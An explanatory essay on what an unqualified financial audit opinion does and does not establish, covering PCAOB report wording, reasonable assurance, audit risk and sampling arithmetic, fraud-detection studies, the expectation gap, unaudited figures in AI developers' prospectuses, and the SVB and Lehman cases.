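# What a clean audit opinion establishes, and whether audits could verify AI safety claims

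## What an unqualified audit opinion says

In a financial statement audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives its opinion on them in a written report. An auditor with no material objection gives an unqualified, or "clean", opinion that the statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under a named accounting framework. Investors and lenders rely on such opinions, and some people who want outside checks on AI developers' safety statements take the financial audit as their model. The auditor undertakes less than the word "clean" suggests, which matters for both uses.

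### Who prepares, who examines and who reads

Management prepares the financial statements, which consist of a balance sheet, statements of income, shareholders' equity and cash flows, and explanatory notes. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002) explains to investors that the auditor then examines them. The auditor can ask for mistakes to be corrected, but the statements remain management's own. Shareholders use them to decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and a bank may read them before it lends. Managers have reasons to show the business in a good light and know far more about it than these readers do, a gap that an outside opinion narrows.

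In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what public companies must file and which parts need an audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, writes the auditing standards for those companies, inspects the firms that audit them and disciplines firms that break its rules. Over 1,600 firms worldwide are registered with it, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) on inspections. The SEC must approve each new PCAOB auditing standard and can later amend or repeal it. Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

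### The wording of the report

US auditors take their wording from the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the standard for reports with an unqualified opinion, which includes a model report. In the opening section, the auditor names the company, the statements and the dates, then states in one sentence that "in our opinion" the statements "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's financial position at the year-end and its results and cash flows for the period, "in conformity with" a named framework. In the next section, "Basis for Opinion", the auditor describes how they worked.

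"In our opinion" marks the sentence as a professional judgement. The auditor states that it reached this judgement through an audit under PCAOB standards and believes the audit gives a reasonable basis for it. The auditor does not guarantee the figures. In the next section, it must state that management is responsible for the accounts and that the auditor is responsible for its opinion on them. Whether the auditor failed therefore depends on the evidence it gathered and how it weighed that evidence, not just on whether an error later comes to light.

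In a clean opinion, "present fairly" applies to the statements taken as a whole, not to cash, inventory or debt separately. It also covers the notes. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the standard on departures from the clean report, the auditor should give a qualified or an adverse opinion if the notes leave out something the framework requires, even if every figure is right.

The phrase "in all material respects" allows for misstatements too slight, in size or in kind, to matter to a reasonable reader's decision. US readers cannot see where the auditor set that threshold. When the PCAOB rewrote the auditor's report in 2017, some commenters asked it to make auditors publish their thresholds, as auditors in the United Kingdom do. The Board declined, for reasons given in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017). Publishing the threshold might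 remove the element of surprise that an audit needs, and might lead readers to forget that the nature of an error matters as well as its amount.

The words "in conformity with" introduce the accounting framework used to judge the statements. For a US company, this is US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Foreign companies that file with the SEC may use international standards instead. The auditor's opinion is that the statements follow the framework, not that they show economic value. In one of the PCAOB's sample reports, a company carries its property and equipment at appraised values, which may well be closer to what the assets would sell for than their old purchase prices are. The auditor gives an adverse opinion because US GAAP requires cost less depreciation and because the company also left out certain deferred taxes.

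"On a test basis" means that the auditor examined a selection of the evidence for the amounts and disclosures in the accounts. If a retailer issued two million invoices in a year, for example, the auditor might trace a few hundred of them to orders, deliveries and payments, sampling more heavily from the parts of the business where mistakes seem more likely. A reader should assume that no outsider looked at most of the transactions.

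The auditor must plan and perform the audit to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the financial statements are free of material misstatement due to "error or fraud". The PCAOB added the words "error or fraud" to the report in 2017, although its standards already required this. The duty covers fraud only when it makes the statements materially wrong, so a theft that leaves them right in all material respects falls outside it. Two accounting firms asked the Board to have auditors explain "reasonable assurance" in the report. The SEC notice records that the Board had found no demand for this among investors and left the phrase unexplained.

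The auditor states that the law and the rules of the SEC and the PCAOB *require* it to be independent of the company. Some commenters wanted the auditor to state that it *is* independent, as auditors do under the ISAs, but the PCAOB kept the weaker wording.

### Four kinds of opinion

An auditor who cannot give an unqualified opinion has three alternatives. The table lists them alongside the unqualified opinion, with the PCAOB's example cases.

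| Opinion | The auditor's conclusion | Sample case |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects | No material objection |
| Qualified | The same, "except for" the effects of a specific matter | The company leaves certain leases out of its assets and debts |
| Adverse | The statements do not present the company's finances fairly | The company values property by appraisal and omits deferred taxes |
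| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The company never counted its inventory, and records of older property costs are gone |

Auditors depart from an unqualified opinion for two reasons. The first is that the accounts do not follow the accounting framework. If the effect is material, the auditor gives a qualified or an adverse opinion, depending on the dollar amount, the item's importance to the company, and how many parts of the statements it affects. The second is that the auditor lacks evidence, for instance because it could not obtain audited accounts for a foreign affiliate. The auditor then gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, depending on how much the missing work mattered. If the client has imposed a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

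The PCAOB also limits how auditors can soften an unfavorable report. A qualified opinion should contain the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is not forceful enough. An auditor who has found a material breach of the framework may not avoid reporting it by disclaiming an opinion. An auditor who issues an adverse opinion or a disclaimer may not vouch for selected items, since readers might think the assurance covers the financial statements as a whole.

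For companies that file with the SEC, the alternatives to a clean opinion mainly serve as a deterrent. The SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) explains that, apart from rare waivers, financial statements with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer do not satisfy the filing rules. The company's annual report then counts as late, which can affect its right to use a simplified form for selling new securities. Management therefore has a strong reason to correct the accounts, or produce the missing evidence, before the auditor signs. Clean opinions should therefore be the norm among listed companies, so a clean opinion alone does little to distinguish one company's accounts from another's.

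A company that is about to fail can still receive a clean opinion if its statements are fair. The auditor must add a "going concern" paragraph if it has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, but the opinion remains unqualified. The auditor also adds a paragraph when the company has corrected a material misstatement in earlier accounts.

### Critical audit matters

The US auditor's report changed little between the 1940s and 2017, though investors had long asked auditors for more than a pass/fail opinion. In 2017 the PCAOB kept that opinion but required auditors to also report critical audit matters. A critical audit matter is one that the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting. It must relate to material accounts or disclosures and have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment".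 The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one.

For example, an auditor discussing a bank's estimate of the loans that its customers will not repay would identify the estimate, explain why it was hard to audit, refer the reader to the relevant accounts and describe how it addressed the matter. That description may cover only the procedures. The auditor may also indicate what the procedures showed, but the PCAOB does not require this, so a reader can learn that the auditor tested the bank's model without learning how narrowly the estimate passed.

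The auditor forms one opinion, on the statements as a whole, and its work on loan losses served that opinion. Such a passage does not give a separate opinion on the estimate or signal a reservation about it. The PCAOB forbids wording that would imply a separate opinion or play down the auditor's responsibility, and it requires an introductory paragraph in which the auditor says it is not giving a separate opinion. An auditor who objects to the estimate and thinks the effect is material must qualify the opinion or make it adverse.

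Investors generally supported the requirement. According to the SEC notice, some companies, smaller accounting firms and audit committee members opposed it, arguing that the new passages would repeat the company's own disclosures and raise costs. Several kinds of audit are exempt, including those of most investment companies and of "emerging growth companies", a class of newer public companies with lighter duties. Auditors working under the ISAs report similar items, called "key audit matters".

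### The separate opinion on internal control

Larger US public companies also need an opinion from the same auditor on their internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would not be prevented or caught. If the auditor finds even one, it must give an adverse opinion on control, unless a restriction on its work prevents it from giving any opinion.

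A company can receive an adverse opinion on control and a clean opinion on its statements, because a material weakness may exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement. For example, one employee might be able to both add a supplier to the system and approve payments to it, with nobody reviewing either step. The auditor reports a material weakness. Because it cannot rely on the company's checks, it also examines many more payments directly, and finds them genuine. The accounts are right this year, and the auditor can say so, although the company had no reliable way to ensure this. The auditor must disclose whether the adverse opinion on control affected its opinion on the statements. SEC staff do not list an adverse control opinion among the reports that make a filing deficient, so in practice it is a more visible warning than an adverse opinion on the statements.

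Fewer companies may soon need an audit opinion on their controls. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the requirement to companies whose public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) has been at least $2 billion for two consecutive years (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that the change would newly exempt 26.7% of registrants (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). The companies still covered would account for 93.5% of total public float (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). All companies would still have their financial statements audited, and their management would still assess controls every year (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026).

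### The stages of an audit

An audit starts with risk assessment and planning, which the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* group together. The auditor studies the company, its industry and its controls, and works down from the statements as a whole to individual accounts. For each important account, the auditor considers management's implicit assertions that the assets exist, the list of debts is complete, the valuations are sound, and the company owns what it reports, then asks how each could be wrong. The auditor uses the answers to plan the audit, because the riskiest areas should get the most work.

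The auditor then tests the company's controls, for example by checking whether the reviews the company requires took place. It also tests the figures directly, by attending an inventory count or writing to customers to confirm what they owe. If the controls are reliable, the auditor can ordinarily do less direct testing. The stages overlap in practice, and the auditor may return to its assessment of the risks if testing turns up something unexpected.

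Near the end of the audit, the auditor evaluates the misstatements it has found and obtains a signed letter in which management confirms what it has told the auditor. If management refuses to sign in an audit of internal control, the auditor must either withdraw or disclaim an opinion, according to the PCAOB. The auditor also informs the audit committee in writing of any material weakness before issuing its report on internal control.

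The report is issued at the end of the audit, and its date cannot be earlier than the day the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. If facts that undermine the opinion emerge later, the auditor may have to withdraw it.

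## What "reasonable assurance" means

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of assurance. Under the PCAOB's AS 1000, which applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, the auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level". Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. ISA 200, the corresponding international standard, defines reasonable assurance in much the same way, and neither standard sets a percentage.

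AS 1000 replaced four older standards that the PCAOB had adopted from the accounting profession in 2003. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024), the older text said that assurance cannot be absolute because of the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud. An auditor works from samples, estimates and other people's documents, which can support a conclusion without proving it. People who commit fraud also try to make that evidence look right.

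An auditor only has to take due professional care, unlike a guarantor, who has to pay if what they guaranteed turns out to be false, however careful they were. Under AS 1000, due professional care includes having a questioning attitude and not assuming that management is either honest or dishonest.

Accountants also offer a lower level, called limited assurance, which US public companies typically get when their quarterly accounts are reviewed. The reviewer mostly questions management and checks whether the figures look plausible beside earlier ones, and does not normally write to customers or attend an inventory count. The reviewer usually concludes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts need material changes. The value of that conclusion depends on how much work the reviewer did, because someone who did almost none could truthfully write the same sentence.

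### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work with a model of how a wrong opinion comes about. It has three parts:

- Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a material misstatement, before considering any controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will not prevent or catch the misstatement in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

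Textbooks usually multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In AS 1101, its standard on audit risk, the PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of these components but gives no formula or percentages. Multiplying the components is still a useful way to see how they affect each other.

Suppose an auditor is testing whether a company's reported sales happened and wants audit risk to be no more than 5% (the numbers here are illustrative). Managers' bonuses depend on sales, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 80%. The controls over sales are mediocre, so the auditor puts control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50), or 12.5%, so the auditor has to plan tests that would miss a material misstatement no more than one time in eight. If the controls were worthless, control risk would be 100% and the limit would fall to 6.25%. If they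 were good enough to put control risk at 20%, the limit would rise to about 31% and the auditor could do much less testing.

Detection risk is the only part the auditor can change directly. The auditor can choose stronger tests, such as asking customers to confirm what they owe instead of reading the company's copies of invoices. It can also test closer to the year-end or examine more items.

The percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies. Insurers can count how many houses burned down last year, but auditors have no similar count of misstatements at companies with the same bonuses, controls and staff, and any such count would leave out the misstatements nobody found. The auditor bases its view of inherent risk on what it learns about the company and the account, and its view of control risk on tests of the controls. Two competent auditors could reasonably settle on 60% and 80%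 for the same risk. Detection risk also depends on how well the audit team does its work, which no plan can guarantee.

Multiplying the risks causes another problem when management commits the fraud, because all three then rise together. Senior managers can create false sales, override the controls that should stop them and mislead the auditor who asks about them. In the example, suppose that override raises control risk to 100% and deception raises detection risk to 50%. Audit risk is then 40%, eight times the target, even though the auditor followed its plan. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, investigators named override as the main control weakness in 19% of cases.

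### What a sample can show

Suppose an auditor picks 59 of a retailer's two million invoices at random and finds that all are correct. If 5% of the invoices were wrong, each pick would have a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 59 were correct would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 invoices, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high to support that statement.

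The total number of invoices hardly matters. A sample of 59 would support the same statement about 20,000 invoices as about two million. But an error rate just under 5% would still mean almost 100,000 wrong invoices at this retailer. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need a sample of 299 invoices without an error. If the sample contained one error, the auditor would need to test 93 invoices to support the original 5% limit.

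The result also measures the number of wrong invoices, not their value, and one large false invoice can matter more than thousands of small errors. So auditors may pick some items by hand, such as every invoice above a certain amount or any that look suspicious. Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, this does not count as sampling, and the auditor cannot project the results to the other invoices. If software can test every item, the auditor may not need a sample.

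The arithmetic assumes that every invoice has the same chance of selection and that the auditor will recognize a wrong one. Someone committing fraud can make both assumptions false. A sales manager might leave the fictitious invoices off the list that the auditor samples from, or find out which invoices the auditor has picked and prepare supporting papers for those. The auditor would then see 59 clean invoices whether or not there was a fraud, so the sample would not be evidence either way. The PCAOB requires auditors to test whether company-produced information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over it, which makes it harder to leave invoices off the list.

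Disguising false invoices makes sampling much less effective, even if the disguise sometimes fails. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of the invoices are false and that nine out of ten false ones would pass inspection. Only 0.5% of all invoices would then look false, and the auditor would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong in a sample of 59. To be as confident as before, the auditor would need to sample 598 invoices.

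Most fraudsters try to conceal what they have done. Investigators in ACFE's survey reported fraudulent physical documents in 39% of cases, altered physical documents in 33%, and no concealment in only 11%. Auditors do not have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must investigate further if something suggests that a document is not genuine.

### What a clean opinion adds

The audit risk model helps an auditor decide how much work to do. An investor with a clean opinion in hand has a different question, which is how likely the accounts are to be materially wrong anyway. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

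chance after a clean opinion = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the chance of a material misstatement before the audit, and *d* is the share of material misstatements that the audit catches. The formula assumes that auditors never object to correct accounts and never give a clean opinion to a company whose misstatement they catch.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have materially misstated accounts, so *p* is 5%. If audits catch 70% of the misstatements, they catch 35 of those companies and miss 15. Auditors then give clean opinions to 965 companies, of which 15, or about 1.6%, have materially misstated accounts. If audits catch only 20%, 40 of the 990 companies with clean opinions, or about 4%, have materially misstated accounts. In practice, most companies that are caught would correct their accounts and then receive a clean opinion, which changes the rates only slightly, to 1.5%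 and 4%.

The table gives the chance of a material misstatement after a clean opinion for three starting points. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance before the audit | Audit catches 70% | Audit catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 16.7% |

A clean opinion from a weak audit barely changes a reader's estimate of the chance of misstatement. Even after a good audit, the chance before the audit matters a great deal. A company with a 20% chance of misstatement and a good audit is still riskier than one with a 5% chance and a poor audit. An investor who already has reasons to worry about a company should therefore keep most of them in mind after reading a clean opinion.

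The same arithmetic shows why an audit risk of 5% does not mean that 5% of clean opinions are wrong. In the earlier example, inherent and control risk together gave a 40% chance that reported sales were materially wrong before the auditor tested them, and the tests would miss one such misstatement in eight. In 100 such cases, the auditor would miss 5 misstatements and correctly accept 60 sets of sales figures, so 5 of the 65 accepted sets, or 7.7%, would be materially wrong.

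The catch rate also probably differs between kinds of misstatement. Fraud can be harder to catch than an honest calculation mistake because a fraudster may create documents to get past the check. If an audit catches 70% of errors and 20% of frauds, a clean opinion should reassure readers much more about errors than about fraud.

### How often auditors uncover fraud

Nobody knows what share of material misstatements audits catch, because researchers can only estimate how many exist, including those that never come to light. They can count how known frauds were discovered, and in both of the best-known counts, outside auditors detected a small share.

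For the 2026 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, ACFE asked certified fraud examiners about the largest occupational fraud that each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against the organization they work for. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External audits led to the discovery of 2%, although 83% of the victim organizations had external audits of their financial statements.

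That 2% is a poor measure of how well auditors do their main job. Only 6% of the cases involved fraud in the financial statements, while 90% involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. A theft of that size may well be too small to make a large company's accounts materially wrong, so an auditor could miss it and still give the right opinion. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss more than three times that of the whole sample.

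The choice of respondents may also lower the figure. Internal auditors made up 22% of respondents and external auditors 2%, and people tend to know most about the cases their own colleagues found. ACFE also left out investigations in which the examiner was not reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, and a survey of investigators cannot include frauds that nobody investigated.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied cases closer to the ones that worry investors. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that courts had dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million and several other groups. This left 216 alleged frauds, including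 Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first brought each alleged fraud to light.

In 152 of the cases, someone outside the company's management and board exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) in 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators in 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, or about 16 cases, and the SEC exposed 7%. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7%.

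All of these companies were large enough to have had audits every year, so 10.5% looks low. But the sample also includes wrongdoing unrelated to accounting, which an auditor would have had little reason to find. Nearly all the cases settled without an admission, so some may have been mistakes or negligence rather than fraud. Dyck and colleagues also point out that they could not see frauds that nobody caught or that someone stopped before the public heard of them. When an auditor makes management reverse a false sale before the accounts come out, no one files a lawsuit, so the figure probably understates what auditors find.

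Counts of known frauds also omit those that people didn't attempt because they expected an audit. ACFE found a median loss of $100,000 at organizations with audited financial statements and $150,000 at those without, and the frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. These differences are consistent with deterrence and earlier detection but don't establish either, because larger organizations were more likely to have both audits and other fraud controls. In the same survey, 91% of organizations with at least 100 employees had such audits, against 51% of smaller ones, and the larger organizations were also far more likely to have hotlines, fraud training and internal auditors. If audits deter fraud, they lower the reader's starting probability of misstatement in the Bayes calculation, before the auditor tests anything.

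Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after the US profession adopted a new standard on fraud, SAS 99, in October 2002. They consider the rise consistent with the greater responsibility the standard gave auditors. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the standard, because there were so few cases and because Enron's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came in the same period. But the rise does suggest that auditors were technically able to uncover more than the earlier 6%. They also had a commercial reason to keep quiet, because half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

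### The expectation gap

Dyck and colleagues recount an interview in which the head of one of the four largest accounting firms complained that investors seem to treat an audit as assurance of a company's financial health. He said an audit only attests to the accuracy of the financial statements, based on information from the company itself. Researchers call this kind of mismatch the expectation gap. According to Lee and Ali's *The 'Knowledge Gap' and 'Deficient Performance Gap' between Auditors and Corporate Managers*, the Cohen Commission, a US inquiry into auditors' responsibilities, considered in 1978 whether there was a gap between what the public expects or needs and what auditors can reasonably accomplish.

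Surveys show that the gap is large for fraud. In a 1994 US study by Epstein and Geiger, 47% of investors wanted *absolute* assurance that financial statements contain no material errors, and 71% wanted it for fraud. In *The audit expectation gap*, Quick (2020) reviewed decades of such studies from many countries and found that they most often identified a gap in fraud detection.

The most influential attempt to break the gap down is Porter's 1993 study in New Zealand. She asked auditors, company officers, analysts, lawyers, journalists and members of the public about 30 possible duties of an auditor, and compared what people expected with how well they thought auditors performed. She divided the difference into three parts:

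| Part of the gap | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient standards | People reasonably expect a duty that the law and auditing standards do not impose | 50% |
| Unreasonable expectations | People expect something that auditors cannot reasonably do | 34% |
| Deficient performance | The duty exists, and people think that auditors perform it badly | 16% |

These are shares of people's unmet expectations, not of failed audits. The last row depends on respondents' impressions, and regulators' inspections are better evidence of auditors' performance. The other two depend on which duties a researcher considers reasonable, which is itself disputed. When Porter and Gowthorpe later compared New Zealand with the United Kingdom, they found gaps of similar size, but the largest part was unreasonable expectations in the United Kingdom and deficient standards in New Zealand.

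The auditing profession has tended to blame the gap on users who misunderstand audits. If that is right, teaching users what an audit involves, or explaining it better in the auditor's report, should narrow the gap. The studies in Quick's review only partly support this. Irish students who took an auditing course misunderstood auditors' duties less afterwards, but a US study found that students still differed significantly from professional auditors after a similar course. Longer audit reports also had mixed effects. In one British experiment, a longer report changed readers' views but also raised their expectations about matters it did not mention.

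Critics of the profession reply that many of these expectations are reasonable and that the standards should rise to meet them. Porter's 50% figure supports them, at least for New Zealand. So does a 1991 US survey of judges, who expected auditors to search actively for fraud. In Barbados, auditors considered fraud detection management's job, but users and managers disagreed. ACCA, an international accountancy body, takes a middle position. It distinguishes between the public's lack of knowledge about audits, auditors' failure to follow existing standards, and the need for audits to evolve. It argues that better public knowledge would help the discussion, but that reform does not have to wait for it.

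No auditor can provide the absolute assurance about fraud that some investors want, because an auditor could examine every invoice and still accept a good forgery. But US standards already require auditors to look for material fraud, so the profession's complaint about misinformed users is weak when it is aimed at investors who expect this.

The harder disagreement is over how much more searching is worth paying for. In the example of 1,000 companies, raising the catch rate from 20% to 70% would expose 25 more sets of misstated accounts, but all 1,000 companies would pay for the extra work. Whether it is worth the money depends on how much the work costs and how much harm those 25 would have done, neither of which can be determined from a survey of what people expect from auditors.

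## Which figures an audit covers

Under PCAOB rules, a clean opinion covers only the statements, notes and schedules identified in the auditor's report, for the dates given there. It does not cover the rest of the annual report, even figures printed opposite the audited statements.

### Figures outside the opinion

A US annual report also contains a description of the business, a list of risks and management's discussion of the results, often with comments on the outlook. Companies publish more figures and forecasts in earnings releases, investor presentations and interviews. Many of the numbers investors quote come from these sources.

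Adjusted profit is one such number. To calculate it, a company takes its profit under GAAP and leaves out costs it considers unrepresentative. In a prospectus published in October 2026, before it listed its shares, the AI developer Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year and an adjusted operating profit of $1,618 million for the same six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. SEC rules require a company to show how it got from one figure to the other, but management chooses what to leave out.

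GAAP figures can also give an odd picture. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, and $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments, whose value rose because the company had become more valuable. A reader may well learn more about the business from the adjusted figure, but no auditor has given an opinion on it.

Operating metrics, such as user counts, are less closely tied to the accounts. Christopher reports in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. GAAP has detailed rules for revenue but doesn't define a user, so a company can decide for itself whether to count someone with two accounts twice. An auditor would need agreed criteria for counting users before it could give an opinion on the number.

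Anthropic's prospectus has many figures of this kind. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists several, including the claim that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. In an annual audit, the auditor would check whether the sales were genuine, but would not normally check how many customers were breaking the terms.

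### Reading "other information"

Auditors call the rest of a document that contains audited financial statements "other information". O'Reilly's *AU-C 720 Other Information in Documents Containing Audited Financial Statements*, a guide to the standard for US audits outside the PCAOB's remit, gives employment data, planned capital expenditures and financial ratios as examples. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2710*, a public company's auditor should read the other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but has no obligation to perform procedures to corroborate it.

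For example, a chief executive might write in the annual report's letter to shareholders that sales grew by 40% and that the company has 12 million active customers. If the audited statements show growth of 30%, an auditor who reads the letter should catch the first claim. The customer count could be twice the true number without contradicting the statements.

If management refuses to correct a material inconsistency, the auditor can describe it in a paragraph added to the audit report, withhold the report or resign. An auditor who notices a false statement that does not conflict with the accounts should raise it with management, but does not have to search for such statements.

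The international standard, ISA 720, requires more. The auditor must also compare the other information with what it learned during the audit and state in its report whether it found anything wrong. For example, an auditor who saw a closed factory during an inventory count would have to respond if the company claimed that every factory was running. The auditor still does not test the other information the way it tests the accounts. In the United States, the auditor's report normally mentions other information only if there is a problem with it.

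AS 2710 does not apply to the prospectus for a new share sale. The banks selling the shares usually ask the auditor for a "comfort letter", in which the auditor reports whether certain figures match the company's accounting records. The letter is for the banks, and investors do not normally see it.

| Figures | What a US auditor does |
|---|---|
| Annual statements, notes and schedules named in the report | Audits them |
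| Supplementary figures that the framework requires, such as an oil company's estimated reserves | Questions management and compares them with the audited statements |
| Quarterly statements | Reviews them |
| Management's discussion and the rest of the annual report | Reads them for material inconsistencies |
| Earnings releases, interviews and leaked figures | Has no general duty to check them |

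### What a quarterly review adds

US public companies file financial statements for each of the first three quarters of the year, and an independent accountant must review them first. The review gives limited assurance at most. Its main benefit is that someone who knows the company's accounts asks about unusual changes months before the annual audit and may get an error corrected early. Investors often do not see a report on the review, because the company has to file one only if it states in the filing that an accountant has reviewed the figures.

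Quarterly figures remain unaudited even after the annual audit. If a company records $50 million of April's sales in March to meet a target, it overstates its first quarter and understates its second, but the total for the year is right, so an auditor could properly give a clean opinion on the year. The balance sheet shows only what the company owned and owed on a single day.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the going-concern test

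On 24 February 2023, KPMG signed a clean opinion on the accounts of SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a clean report on such a large bank two weeks before it failed meant trouble for the auditor, but KPMG stood by its audit.

SVB's main weakness was visible in its accounts. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. US accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. SVB recorded $91.3 billion of bonds this way and stated on the balance sheet that their market value was $76.2 billion. The difference of about $15 billion was nearly as large as shareholders' equity, about $16 billion, so a reader could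 work out that SVB would be close to insolvent if it had to sell the bonds. SVB also reported that its deposits had fallen from about $189 billion to $173 billion during the year. About $151 billion of deposits was above the insurance limit, so the customers holding that money had reason to withdraw it quickly if they became worried.

KPMG's report on SVB had no going-concern paragraph, which an auditor adds when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive. Under AS 2415, the PCAOB's going-concern standard, the auditor looks no further ahead than one year after the balance sheet date. It bases its judgement on the conditions and events it knows about when it signs, and on whether management's plans for dealing with them are likely to work. It does not have to predict what will happen later. Under the standard, readers should not take the absence of a going-concern paragraph as assurance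 that the company will survive.

When KPMG signed its audit opinion, SVB was profitable and met its regulators' capital requirements. On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. KPMG had not said in its opinion that customers' deposits were safe.

Outsiders would need to see KPMG's working papers to judge whether it did a good audit. To accept the bonds at cost, KPMG needed evidence that SVB could hold them to maturity, so the audit had to cover whether depositors would stay. If SVB could not hold the bonds, it would have had to write them down to market value and lose most of its equity. The critical audit matter in KPMG's report was about expected losses on loans, not the bonds, so readers can learn little from the report about how KPMG tested SVB's ability to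 hold the bonds.

A going-concern paragraph in a bank's accounts can also cause the run it warns about. Auditors therefore have good reason to be careful about adding one, but AS 2415 makes no exception for banks.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, exploited the fact that a balance sheet shows a company's finances on a single day. Investors were worried about Lehman's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity, so the bank lowered the ratio around the end of each quarter.

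Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This amounts to a secured loan, and accountants normally treat it as one, so the bonds stay on the balance sheet and the bank adds a debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash, instead of the more usual 102%. It argued that it had given up control of the bonds because the cash was too little to guarantee that it could replace them. On that basis, it could record a sale under SFAS 140, the US accounting rule at the time.

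A hypothetical bank with assets of $1,000, debts of $960 and equity of $40 has a leverage of 25. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over bonds worth $52.50 for $50 in cash and records the remaining $2.50 as an asset representing its right to buy the bonds back. It uses the cash to repay other debts. Its assets are now $950 and its leverage is 23.75. A few days later it borrows $50 and buys back the bonds, and its leverage returns to 25.

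The bankruptcy court's examiner, Anton Valukas, reported in March 2010 that Lehman had moved $38.6 billion off its balance sheet in this way at the end of November 2007 and about $50 billion at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported a net leverage ratio (which leaves out some low-risk assets) of 12.1 for the end of May 2008, but without the transactions it would have been 13.9. Valukas concluded that Lehman used the transactions to improve its balance sheet and did not tell investors about them. He did not decide whether Lehman had complied with SFAS 140, because he thought the lack of disclosure was misleading either way.

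Valukas also found enough evidence to support a malpractice claim against Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, though he did not find the firm liable. In his account, Ernst & Young knew about Repo 105 and did not challenge Lehman's failure to disclose it. In June 2008 Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive, told the auditors how much Lehman was moving at the end of the quarter. Valukas wrote that they did not properly investigate Lee's claims or tell the audit committee about them.

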